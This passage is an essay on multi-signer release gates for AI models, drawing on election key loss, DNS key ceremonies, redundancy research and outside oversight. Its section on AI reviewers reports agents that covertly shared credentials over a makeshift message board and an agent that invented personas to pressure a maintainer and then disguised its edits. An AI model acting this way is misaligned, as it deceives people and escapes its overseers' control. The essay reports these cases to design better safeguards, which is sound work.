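The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a society of cryptographers, lost the result of its 2025 election after protecting the votes too strictly. Members were due to vote for seven directors and officers from 13 October to 14 November, according to IACR (2025). The voting system, Helios, encrypted the ballots. Three trustees each held part of the key, and all three were needed to decrypt the result.

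The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) needed keys from all three trustees to decrypt its election results, so that no two of them could secretly read individual votes. Schneier reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that one trustee, Moti Yung, lost his key and could not recover it. The encryption worked as designed, so the other two could not decrypt the results. The association annulled the election and ran it again.

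Turner reports on the news site DIGIT that the association adopted a 2-of-3 rule and clearer written procedures for trustees. Yung resigned as a trustee, and Michel Abdalla replaced him for the new vote. Under the new rule, votes can still be decrypted if one key is lost, but two trustees can also decrypt them without the third, so voters now have to trust that no two trustees will collude. That seems a sensible trade-off for a society whose members can vote again.

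Losing a decryption key does more damage than losing a signing key. If Heron's head of security loses a signing key, the deputy can sign while the company replaces it. The company doesn't need a backup of the signing key, and a backup would give thieves another target. But if the company encrypts Heron's weights and loses the only decryption key, it loses that copy of the model. So it needs recovery shares for the decryption key, with a threshold low enough that it can still recover the key if some shares are lost.

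Those shares can also let people bypass the release gate. If five engineers in the research department could rebuild the decryption key, they could run Heron without asking anyone in safety or security. The recovery rule should require people from all three functions, just as a release does.

### Replacing a key that everyone trusts

IANA has replaced the DNS master key only twice, in 2018 and on 11 October 2026. Changing it is hard because computers around the world use its public half to check signatures and need the new public half before the old key stops signing. IANA generated the latest key in April 2024 and published its public half in January 2025, 21 months before using the key.

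The change went largely as planned. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's announcement that the switch was complete but some systems were affected. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found two reports of trouble. An administrator said older mail servers could no longer look up signed domains, which delayed email, and a router owner found that the device's software recognised only the old key. IANA plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

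IANA had intended to change the key every three years. CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* attributes part of the delay in replacing it to the pandemic. IANA generated a replacement in 2023 but suspended that work and started again on newer equipment, according to ICANN (2024). The emergency arrangements kept the DNS working, but the disruption helped keep one master key in use for eight years.

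Heron's company can replace the public keys on its own servers in a day. If customers' machines also check its signatures, the company should send them the next key well in advance and test that they accept it. Otherwise, a routine change of signer could stop those machines from loading a legitimate model.

### Practising for a release gate

People forget procedures that they rarely use, and a lost key may go unnoticed until someone needs it. Heron's company could run a short drill every three months:

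1. All six signers, including the deputies, use their real keys to sign a test manifest that only a test environment will accept. Anyone who can't sign gets a replacement key before a real release is waiting.
2. Recovery shareholders rebuild the decryption key inside a spare HSM and decrypt a small test file. Staff then erase the HSM.
3. An auditor compares each step with the script and records every departure from it.

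The second step exposes the recovery shares to some risk, so the company might do it only once a year. The company still needs to do it, because an untested backup may turn out to be useless. A drill during the voting period might have revealed the loss of Yung's key before the election ended, though it would not have restored the key.

IANA also gets practice from ordinary staff turnover. Its list of ceremonies shows that it replaced the holders of ten of the 14 officer posts across its two sites between August 2022 and November 2025. It never replaced more than two at one ceremony, so most of the people at each site already knew the procedure. Its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024) has separate instructions for when an officer's deposit-box key is unavailable and for recovering a safe combination. Heron's company should likewise decide in advance how to handle a lost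 key.

Publishing the records lets outsiders check whether the company follows its own rules. IANA's auditors found four departures from the required controls in 2023, the first in many years, and ICANN disclosed them along with the audit report. An AI company probably couldn't publish a video of its signers discussing an unreleased model, but it could publish each manifest's hash, the rule it applied and any use of the emergency override, and give the other records to an auditor.

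A full ceremony would be too slow for most changes to a model. ICANN starts planning each one six months ahead, and the participants spend two or three hours in a secure room. An AI company may change its filters or system prompt every week. If each change required a ceremony, staff would soon look for ways to avoid it.

The DNS avoids this by using the master key only to approve working keys, which Verisign uses for routine signing. Heron's company could hold a ceremony a few times a year to approve the list of signers and the release rules. Between ceremonies, the signers would use their own devices to approve new weights, and the on-call pair would handle small changes to the prompt. Each working key for the root zone can be used only for a limited time, and the on-call pair's authority should also expire unless the next ceremony renews it.

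## Do several signers check more carefully than one, and do they collude?

The calculations behind Heron's quorum assumed that adding signers does not change how each one behaves. Scott Sagan, whose work on redundancy helps to explain the failures at Minot, challenged that assumption in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the September 2001 attacks, experts urged the United States to post more guards at nuclear sites, but Sagan warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes his argument at length.

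Part of it concerns common-mode errors, another name for common-cause failures. A new part can damage the parts already there. Sagan uses the example of jet engines, and assumes that 40% of engine failures are violent enough to stop every other engine. Suppose each engine has a 10% chance of failing and the plane can fly on one. The chance of losing all power is 10% with one engine, 8.2% with two and 11.5% with three, so the third engine makes the plane less safe. (Real engines fail far less often, but the pattern is the same.)

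When a model's release requires several signatures, one bad signer can't approve it alone. But a company that adds signers without requiring more signatures gives attackers more keys to choose from. If each signer has a 2% chance of being compromised, requiring 3 signatures from a group of 9 instead of a group of 5 makes a wrongful release about eight times as likely.

Sagan also expected shirking, in which people make less effort because they believe others will catch any mistake. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that this contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. Someone had apparently installed switches upside down, and more than 100 reviewers had missed it. But Norman has no direct evidence that they shirked, and they may instead have shared a blind spot.

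Finally, people may take more risks because they trust the backup. Sagan applies this to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launching in unusually cold weather in January 1986. Each critical joint in its booster rockets had two rubber seals. Four senior managers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, first supported a delay but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second seal, although the cold had stiffened both. The official inquiry instead stressed pressure to launch, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan stressed procedures that had made growing risks look acceptable. Heron's engineers could make the mistake Sagan describes if they submitted a doubtful model because three people would check it.

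### How much does shirking matter?

Sagan illustrated shirking with assumed numbers, in which a single guard is 75% effective and each extra guard makes every guard 15 percentage points less effective. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) showed how much the result depends on that assumption. The table applies Sagan's version and two of Bunn's alternatives to people checking a release. It gives the chance that at least one person notices a fault, if they miss faults independently.

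| People checking | Each extra person takes 15 points off everyone | Each extra person cuts everyone's effectiveness by 15% | Each extra person cuts everyone's effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In Sagan's version, six people are useless, which Bunn considered implausible because many facilities employ large guard forces. Bunn also pointed out that there was no public data on how strong the effect is, and that a very small team may not have enough people for a two-person rule. According to CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), Sagan later said the exchange had made both of them realise how little good empirical work existed on insider threats. Three people do well in every column, which somewhat supports a small quorum whose members all read the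 evidence.

### What a second nurse catches

Hospitals have better data. Many require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it, particularly if the drug is dangerous or the patient is a child. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the answer without knowing the first nurse's. In a primed check, the first nurse says something that could influence the second, such as "This is 5 millilitres, isn't it?"

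*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021) observed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared it with the patient's records to find errors. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses made a primed check for 92.5% of these and an independent one for 1% (36 doses). The rest had an incomplete check or none.

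Where policy required a double check of medication doses, the check made no clear difference to errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

The nurses did better when they could choose whether to double-check. They double-checked about a quarter of the 1,577 doses for which policy did not require it, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. The errors that remained were also less serious. A nurse who asks for help may have a particular doubt, so the second nurse knows what to look for. But careful nurses may also ask for help more often, which would explain some of the difference.

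The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether independent checking works. It does show that people can follow a two-person rule almost every time while rarely doing the independent checks that justify it.

Other research leaves open whether a second checker reduces errors. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), a systematic review, covered 13 studies and rated three as good quality. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only how often staff followed the policy. Only three of the 13 studies reported whether and how they separated independent checks from primed ones, in which the first checker shares information that could influence the second.

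Simulations show that staff can miss an error while checking for it, or skip most of the check. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors were still correctable when the nurses double-checked the drug, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and did not notice the error. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff spotted or avoided a median of six of the eight hazards in the room, but carried out a median of only one of the seven items in the double check.

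### Keeping Heron's signers from priming each other

A release signer is easy to prime. A head of security who receives the message "Safety and research have signed, all tests passed, we just need you" learns which answer is expected and that two colleagues have already given it. Citibank's three approvers had a similar problem, because they all held the same mistaken belief.

Heron's company could run each approval in this order:

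1. Each signer receives the manifest and the test results, with no recommendation and no sign of who has already responded.
2. Each signer answers a few questions that the summary doesn't answer, such as which safety test had the worst result, then records a provisional verdict and any doubts.
3. The system shows everyone's verdicts at the same time, and the signers discuss them.
4. Each signer signs the manifest or refuses.

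The second step is like having the second nurse calculate the dose. The company should keep the provisional verdicts, because they show whether a signer had doubts and dropped them after hearing from a more senior colleague. Discussion is still useful, since a concern from the safety team may mean little to the head of research until someone explains it.

The evidence for this order is indirect. None of the hospital studies tested it, and comparing two readings of a syringe is much simpler than judging a model. But the procedure would take little effort for a few major releases a year, and the company could use its planted errors to test whether the procedure catches more than ordinary approval.

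### When a second person makes cheating easier

Careful signers can still agree to approve something they know is wrong. The usual argument for a two-person rule is that corruption becomes harder when two people must take part, and economists have tested this with games played for money.

Schickora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, had 192 people in Munich play a game that modelled bribery without mentioning it. A briber could offer an official up to 12 units of money, and the experimenter tripled the amount. An official who accepted could then do the briber a favour, which cost the official 4 units, earned the briber 16 and cost the public 24. The public was either other participants or the charity Doctors Without Borders, which received a smaller donation whenever the favour was done. The same people played together for ten rounds.

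In some groups, two officials had to decide together. If they disagreed twice, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they still disagreed, the honest choice took effect, so either official could veto a corrupt deal.

With one official, 25% of possible deals succeeded. If two officials had each agreed to a quarter of deals independently, both would have agreed to only about 6%. With two officials, 47% of deals succeeded when each received the full bribe, and 42% when they had to split it. Schickora read the officials' messages and concluded that arguments about making money had crowded out concern for the public. Bribers also offered more when two officials had to share the bribe, which partly made up for the split.

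The result doesn't mean that two people are always more corrupt than one. Officials in the game could take the bribe and do nothing in return, which counted as a failed deal. Pairs may have been better than individuals at seeing that a briber who got the favour would pay again in the next round. Heron's signers would be in a similar position if someone rewarded them for each release. When the second person joined the briber's side instead, bribes fell in a repeated game and did not change in a single-round game.

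Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, studied pairs of players with no outsider offering a bribe. Player A privately rolled a die and reported the number. Player B saw the report, then privately rolled and reported a number too. If the two reported numbers matched, each player earned that many euros. Otherwise, both earned nothing. Each pair played 20 rounds.

Pairs in the experiment reported a match 82% of the time, whereas honest pairs would match about 17% of the time. Half of the B players reported a match on every roll. People who made both rolls alone reported matches 55% of the time, so they also lied, but less. B's behaviour was related to A's. All five B players whose partner claimed a six every time reported a match on every roll, compared with five of the other 15.

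Neither player could check the other, and the rolls were private, so we can learn little from the experiment about signers whose work an auditor may read. It does show that a shared reward can make dishonesty feel like cooperation. The cheating among launch officers at Malmstrom was similar in some ways, since the officers helped each other and the scores affected everyone's promotion.

But adding a person reduces bribery when that person's job is to expose the others. *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws* (Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports a bribery experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries. Bribery fell substantially when the game included a monitor who could detect, report and penalise it, which the paper attributes to players expecting the monitor to expose them. Schickora's second official could block a deal but also profited from it. A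 safety signer who shares in a launch bonus is in the same position as that official, while one who reports to the board and gains nothing from the launch is closer to the monitor.

### Changing the partners, the pay and the record

Corrupt bargains depend on trust, so rotating staff should make such bargains harder to keep. In *Staff Rotation*, Abbink (1999) compared a 30-round bribery game between fixed partners with one that matched people at random each round. With random matching, the average bribe was 44% lower (1.65 units instead of 2.93), and bribery caused about two-thirds fewer harmful decisions.

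Later experiments also found that rotating officials reduces corruption, but they differ on how. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed to returning the favour for a bribe. Rotation did not reduce the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that bribed officials returned the favour less often, and acted opportunistically more often, when they faced strangers than when they faced regular partners.

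Heron's company has a head and a deputy in each of its three functions, so it can form eight groups of three signers with one from each function. It could draw a group at random shortly before each release, so that an engineer who wanted a favour would not know whom to approach. The benefit would probably be smaller than in Abbink's game, where players were anonymous, because six colleagues who know each other can keep a bargain whoever signs. The experiments also changed which official dealt with which briber, and did not test rotating two officials who check each other.

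Changing how signers are paid may be more effective. In Gneezy, Saccardo and van Veldhuizen (2016), *Bribery*, two people competed for a prize and could each bribe the referee who chose the winner. The bribes distorted the referee's judgment when the referee could keep only the winner's bribe, but not when the referee kept both, because the decision no longer affected the referee's income. Similarly, when player B earned a fixed €1 per roll in Weisel and Shalvi's experiment, reported matches fell from 82% to about 42%, which was still well above the honest rate.

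Fixing player A's pay had nearly the same effect, even though B decided whether there was a match. So the company should consider more than the signers' own bonuses. If the engineers who prepare the evidence earn a bonus for launching on time, a signer on a fixed salary may still want to help them. Shares are harder to deal with, because almost everyone at an AI company may own some and gain from a successful launch, though a signer from outside might not.

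Recording each vote by name should also discourage collusion, because an investigator would know whom to question. This is an inference from the experiment with monitors, since none of these studies compared named votes with anonymous ones. Names could also be used against honest signers. If the launch manager can see that only the head of safety hasn't signed, that person could face all the pressure. The company could show the manager only whether the release has passed, and give the names to the board and the auditor.

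### Tired signers and launch dates

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, another systematic review, lists the main reasons nurses skip the second check, including frequent interruptions, heavy workloads, having no second nurse nearby, and a belief that the risk is low. All of these could affect an AI company in the week before a launch.

As signers gain experience, they increasingly believe that the risk is low. If one request in 1,000 is bad, a signer who approves everything without reading it will be right 99.9% of the time and finish much sooner than a careful colleague. Months may pass before anything shows the signer that this habit is unsafe. AI agents make this worse, because many ask for permission before running a command or changing a file, and an engineer may approve such requests all day. Heron's release requests should therefore look different from these prompts and arrive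 on a separate device.

Sending signers fewer requests would help more than reminding them to concentrate. Under the rules described earlier, the full quorum approves new weights and two on-call staff handle small changes to the prompt, which saves the signers' attention for decisions that need it. Planted errors also help, because they make bad requests common enough to be worth looking for. If the company sends out ten real manifests and two faulty ones in a year, it will catch a signer who approves everything.

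Norman also warns that the most dedicated workers are the most likely to get around a safety rule that stops them from doing their jobs. They prop open locked doors with waste baskets and write down passwords that are too hard to remember. A signer who trusts the team and wants to help might leave a signing device with an assistant before a flight. The company can prevent some of this by making it easy for a signer to hand the duty over to a deputy.

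Pressure from managers needs a different remedy, since a signer who has read everything can still give in to it. At Thiokol, the engineers who were worried about the cold lacked firm data, and the managers voted unanimously to launch. A company that has announced a date for Heron puts its signers in the same position, because the consequences of delay are obvious and the danger is uncertain. It could avoid this by announcing the date only after the quorum has signed. If it has to commit earlier, it could set the signing deadline two weeks before the launch, so that there is time to repeat a test if someone refuses to sign.

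### Can an AI model be a signer?

An AI reviewer could read every test report and every changed line of code without getting bored. Companies already use AI for related work. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it was using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files and small updates to changes people had already approved.

Only the newer of the two Claude models that re-examined the Claude Code bug found it, so results seem to depend heavily on the model. Running more copies of a weak reviewer would add little, because they have the same weights and tend to miss the same things. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 10% of faults. Both would miss the same fault only 1% of the time if they were fully independent, but about 5.3% of the time if half of each reviewer's misses came from a shared blind spot. Models from different companies should differ more, but they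 may have learned from much of the same text. An earlier version of Heron would be an especially poor choice of reviewer, since it might have helped build the new one and could share any hidden loyalty.

If the company uses several AI reviewers, each should work without seeing the others' verdicts, so that one model's answer doesn't influence the rest. Separate accounts may not be enough to stop them from communicating. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face breach used an internal software store as a message board, where they shared credentials and divided up work for weeks. After OpenAI deleted the board and rebuilt the system, the agents found another way to communicate.

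The most direct warning for release gates comes from a cybersecurity exercise that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 122 times with seven models in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions in ten of those runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and needed a person to approve it. The agent invented several people online and used them to press the project's maintainer, who refused to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

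AISI had given the agents internet access, switched off some of the usual safety filters, and asked them to break into a system. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist quoted by Scientific American, said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." So the incident is better evidence of what an agent can do than of how often one would do it in ordinary use.

Heron's gate would reject approvals from invented reviewers because they have no key on the list of signers. But it can't stop an agent from persuading a real signer, and AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse result. Signers should therefore be suspicious of messages about a pending release, even if several apparent colleagues agree, and confirm them by phone or in person.

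### Should an AI's approval count?

One reason to count an AI reviewer's vote is that human signers may be tired, primed and worried about the launch date, so replacing one of them with a good AI reviewer might catch more faults. An AI reviewer is also available at any hour and has no bonus at stake. Managers must respond to a vote, but they can overlook a report, as they did when OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about GPT-4o. The case for counting the AI's vote will get stronger if AI companies begin to update models faster than people can review them.

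Security is the main argument against giving an AI reviewer a seat. Suppose an AI holds one of the five seats in Heron's original 3-of-5 quorum and an attacker has learned to fool it. The attacker then needs only two of the other four signers. At 2% per signer, the chance of a wrongful release rises from 0.008% to 0.23%, about 30 times as high. The attacker may not have to fool the model, because its signing key sits on a server and whoever administers that server may be able to sign in its name. An AI also can't be held responsible afterwards in the way a head of safety can.

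Heron's company can get most of the benefit without that risk if it lets the AI object but not approve. The verifier would still require signatures from research, safety and security. If the AI reviewer raised a serious objection, the release would wait until all three had read it and signed a written answer. Someone who fooled the AI could keep it from objecting, but would still need all three human signatures. Someone who took over the AI could delay the release, but the signers could overrule its objections.

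Signers should see the AI's report only after they have recorded their own verdicts. Reading it first primes them, and a busy signer may read no further than "no problems found". The company should also track how often the AI's objections turn out to be right, because signers will soon learn to dismiss a reviewer that objects to everything.

An AI's approval could reasonably count as one of the two required for small, reversible changes, such as a system prompt edit within limits set by the quorum. Before giving the AI a larger role, the company would need to know whether it misses the same faults as the human signers. It can measure this by sending every planted error to both the AI and the signers and counting the errors they all miss.

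## Should anyone outside the company hold a signature?

Heron's six signers come from three departments, but they all work for the same company, and its leaders can replace any of them. If the leaders have made up their minds and the staff feel unable to resist, requiring more employees to sign won't help much.

A recent case at OpenAI shows why staff might hesitate to refuse a signature. thezvi reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in an outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. The ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. Whether or not OpenAI had good grounds, a colleague asked to sign could reasonably wonder whether refusing would put their job at risk.

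On the earlier figures, an outside signer could greatly reduce the risk of a wrongful release. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a single failure, such as a captured leadership, leads all three departments to sign. Also requiring a signature from an outside body, which has a head and a deputy too, would cut the risk of a wrongful release from about 1% to about 0.04% and raise the chance of a blocked release only from 3% to 4%. But if half of the failures that capture the company also capture the outside body, the risk is still about 0.5%.

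### Four powers an outsider could have

Outside oversight can include any of these powers:

- **Seeing:** examining the model, the test results or the company's internal discussions
- **Publishing:** telling the public about the findings without the company's permission
- **Delaying:** holding up a release for a limited time
- **Refusing:** blocking a release for as long as the outsider objects, or ordering the company to withdraw a model

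Someone whose signature is required can block a release by not signing, while a regulator must notice a problem and step in. As of December 2026, no outsider appears to have this power over an AI company's releases in general. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closest, since the company needs its approval in one narrow case.

| Outsider | Strongest power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Publishing | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
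| Four assessors at OpenAI | Publishing | OpenAI has to agree to what they examine |
| US government, through voluntary previews | Seeing | Companies can decline |
| US government, through export controls | Refusing | The controls concern access by foreigners |
| European Commission | Refusing | Its authority covers the EU market |
| US government, under a bill drafted by Anthropic | Refusing | A court would have to agree, and the bill is not law |

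### Evaluators inside the companies

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has the broadest access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the hidden text. Newer evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

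OpenAI's assessors work on narrower questions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce, another research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception.

The assessors also have limited contact with staff. Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and must involve the company before a substantive conversation with anyone else, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A researcher quoted in the article said no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to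 deepen the relationships over time.

If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the larger gap for a release gate, because an outside signer would need to know, for example, whether the company had run every test it promised to run.

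METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows how publishing a review differs from having the power to refuse a release. In May, METR (2026) wrote that on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the catastrophic risk from automated AI research was very low. It accepted the conclusion because more evidence had appeared since Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, including METR's own test results. If the release had required METR's signature, METR might have refused at first. That would have delayed a model whose risk METR later agreed was very low, but it would also have required the additional evidence before the release.

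Critics doubt that METR could act as a real check. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away.

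Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that independent evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially, which would exclude some potential signers. A stricter arrangement would also have someone other than the company appoint the evaluator for a fixed term, so that the company couldn't replace one who refused to sign.

### What governments can do

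An executive order in June 2026 created a voluntary preview, in which the US government examines certain models before anyone else outside the company. The threshold for inclusion is classified, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, so outsiders can't tell whether the government has missed a model that meets it.

Ten days after the order, the government showed that it could also stop a model. The Commerce Secretary directed Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended both models for all customers to avoid compliance problems. It had launched Fable 5 three days earlier.

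Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, reports that the directive followed a call from another company, which had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The officials it alerted had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why or saying what had made the model safe. Lawfare (2026) dates the models' return to 1 July and calls the result a licensing system in practice. This process is a poor template for a release gate because nobody outside the government knew what evidence would lead to approval.

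Two proposals would write this power into law. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, relies on licensed private auditors. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton objects that the Act would not require anyone to decide before a launch whether the model should be released. If the auditors overlooked Heron's faults, the company could release it.

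The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October, would make refusal harder. According to The Next Web (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A judge would be a useful check on an official who wanted to punish a company. But because the government would have to prove the danger, a model would be released when the evidence was unclear. Under a signature rule such as Heron's, the company has to persuade the signers, so the same model would not be released.

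A provider doesn't need the European Commission's approval before launching a model, but the EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand information, evaluate general-purpose models and bring in independent experts (Articles 91 and 92). Under Article 93 it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that doesn't comply. Since August 2026 those fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

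The same law already sets a quorum for a different kind of decision. Article 14(5) covers AI systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching a face on camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

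The word "separately" requires something like the independent checks that nurses rarely made. But both people can work for the organisation that wants to act on the match, and the rule covers how a system is used after its release. The rule shows that lawmakers are willing to write a two-person requirement for AI into law, and also that they may exempt the users with the most power over the people identified.

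### Keys that outsiders could hold

The company's administrators control the machines, so an outside signature on Heron's manifest works only while the company runs the verifier honestly. Several proposals try to solve this by making the model or the chips unusable without an outsider's key.

Under a proposal called **model locking**, chips would encrypt the weights during training, and a third party would hold the decryption key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* acknowledges that some of its proposed mechanisms are not ready to deploy, particularly those that require hardware changes.

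**Multi-party decryption** divides the third party's power among several bodies. It uses the same Shamir shares as a threshold signature, and can work like this:

1. Five bodies jointly generate a key s. Each holds one share of it, and they publish the matching public key P = s·B.
2. The company encrypts the weights with an ordinary secret number, called the file key.
3. To lock the file key, a machine picks a random number r. It publishes r·B and uses r·P as a mask to hide the file key. It then deletes r and the original file key.
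4. Each body that approves the release multiplies r·B by its share and returns the result.
5. A weighted sum of three results gives s × r·B, which equals r·P. Removing that mask reveals the file key.

The earlier example with a quorum of two shows the arithmetic. The secret was 7, persons 1 and 3 held the shares 10 and 5, and their weights were 7 and 5, all modulo 11. Let B be 1 and r be 4. The mask is 4 × 7 = 28, which leaves 6, so a file key of 3 becomes 9. Person 1 contributes 7 × 10 × 4 = 280, which leaves 5, and person 3 contributes 5 × 5 × 4 = 100, which leaves 1. Together they recover the mask, 6, and 9 − 6 gives back the file key, 3. (With numbers this small anyone could work out the secret, which is why real systems use points on a curve.)

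Elections already use this method, including the one that the cryptographers' society had to rerun. No AI company appears to have described giving outsiders shares of the key to its weights. Outsiders who held shares would also have only one chance to refuse, unless the file key stays inside hardware that will erase it.

Offline licensing would let outsiders withdraw their approval. Each chip would need a signed licence stating how much computing it could do and until when. The chip would check the signature itself, without an internet connection, and stop when the licence ran out. If an outside body had to sign a new licence for Heron's servers each month, it could stop them by not signing the next one.

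*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes giving this power to the people an AI agent affects. Supporters and opponents each contribute from an allowance of a special currency. The system adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side, then squares each total, so that many small contributions count for more than one large one. Five supporters who give 4 units each produce (5 × 2)² = 100, while one opponent who gives 36 units produces only 36. The agent's chips get a licence if support exceeds opposition by a set margin and the agent is within limits certified by safety evaluations. They lose it at the end of the licence period if the lead has become too small.

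The scheme is a mathematical model that nobody has yet used to govern a real agent. Chandra and colleagues say its central open problem is that the agent could manipulate the voters. The concern is realistic, since the agent in AISI's exercise invented people to press for its code. Chandra and colleagues also exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm, where the certified limits must take priority over any vote.

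**Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees** would use a protected part of each chip to enforce rules that its operators couldn't remove, such as a cap on a model's capability. The rules would need updates as AI changed, and whoever could sign an update would control every chip that accepted it. Proposals for international use would therefore require signatures from several governments or other bodies. Researchers have designs and prototypes for parts of such systems. However, chips already in use would not have the feature, so a company could keep running a model on those.

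### For and against an outside veto

The best reason for an outside veto is that internal signatures can't protect against a leadership that controls all the signers. An outsider also has less to gain from the launch, like the monitor in the bribery experiments.

The outsider could be captured too, and a government is the most worrying case. Sexton warns that current or future administrations could use authority over releases for reasons other than safety. Before the June directive, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense had been disputing the use of AI for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A government whose signature was required could withhold it in such a dispute until the company gave way. It could also keep a model for its own use, which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe as one route to a coup.

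Private auditors avoid some of that danger, but under the FRONTIER Act the companies would pay them, so they might approve too easily to keep a client. A panel would be safer than either alone. Heron's company could require approval from any two of a government evaluator, a nonprofit and an evaluator based abroad. None of the three could block or approve a release alone, and on the earlier figures the panel would be unable to assemble two signers 2.8% of the time.

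Outsiders could also leak secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI worried that evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. One measure under discussion would stop people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Hackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. But a signer doesn't need a copy of the weights. The outsider could run tests on the company's machines and take away only a signing key, which would be useless without the company's own signatures.

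Delay is a harder problem because outside evaluators are short-staffed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. The US government's evaluation centre, CAISI, has a budget of $15 million, and Sexton thinks it needs at least $100 million a year. If every release needed an outside signature now, companies would have to wait for overworked evaluators, or the evaluators would sign without looking closely. The company could reduce the load by asking for the outside signature only when a model is significantly more capable or when it can't reverse the release.

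It is also unclear who would be responsible if an approved model caused harm. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) accepts that Anthropic remains responsible for the safety of its models, but a company in court might still cite the outsider's approval. An evaluator who feared being sued could refuse to sign whenever the evidence was uncertain. Chandra and colleagues would cap the liability of a company that stayed within its authorised limits, which would encourage companies to join but could leave victims without full compensation. It would be simpler for the outsider to sign a statement listing only the tests it repeated and the standard it applied, without certifying that Heron is safe.

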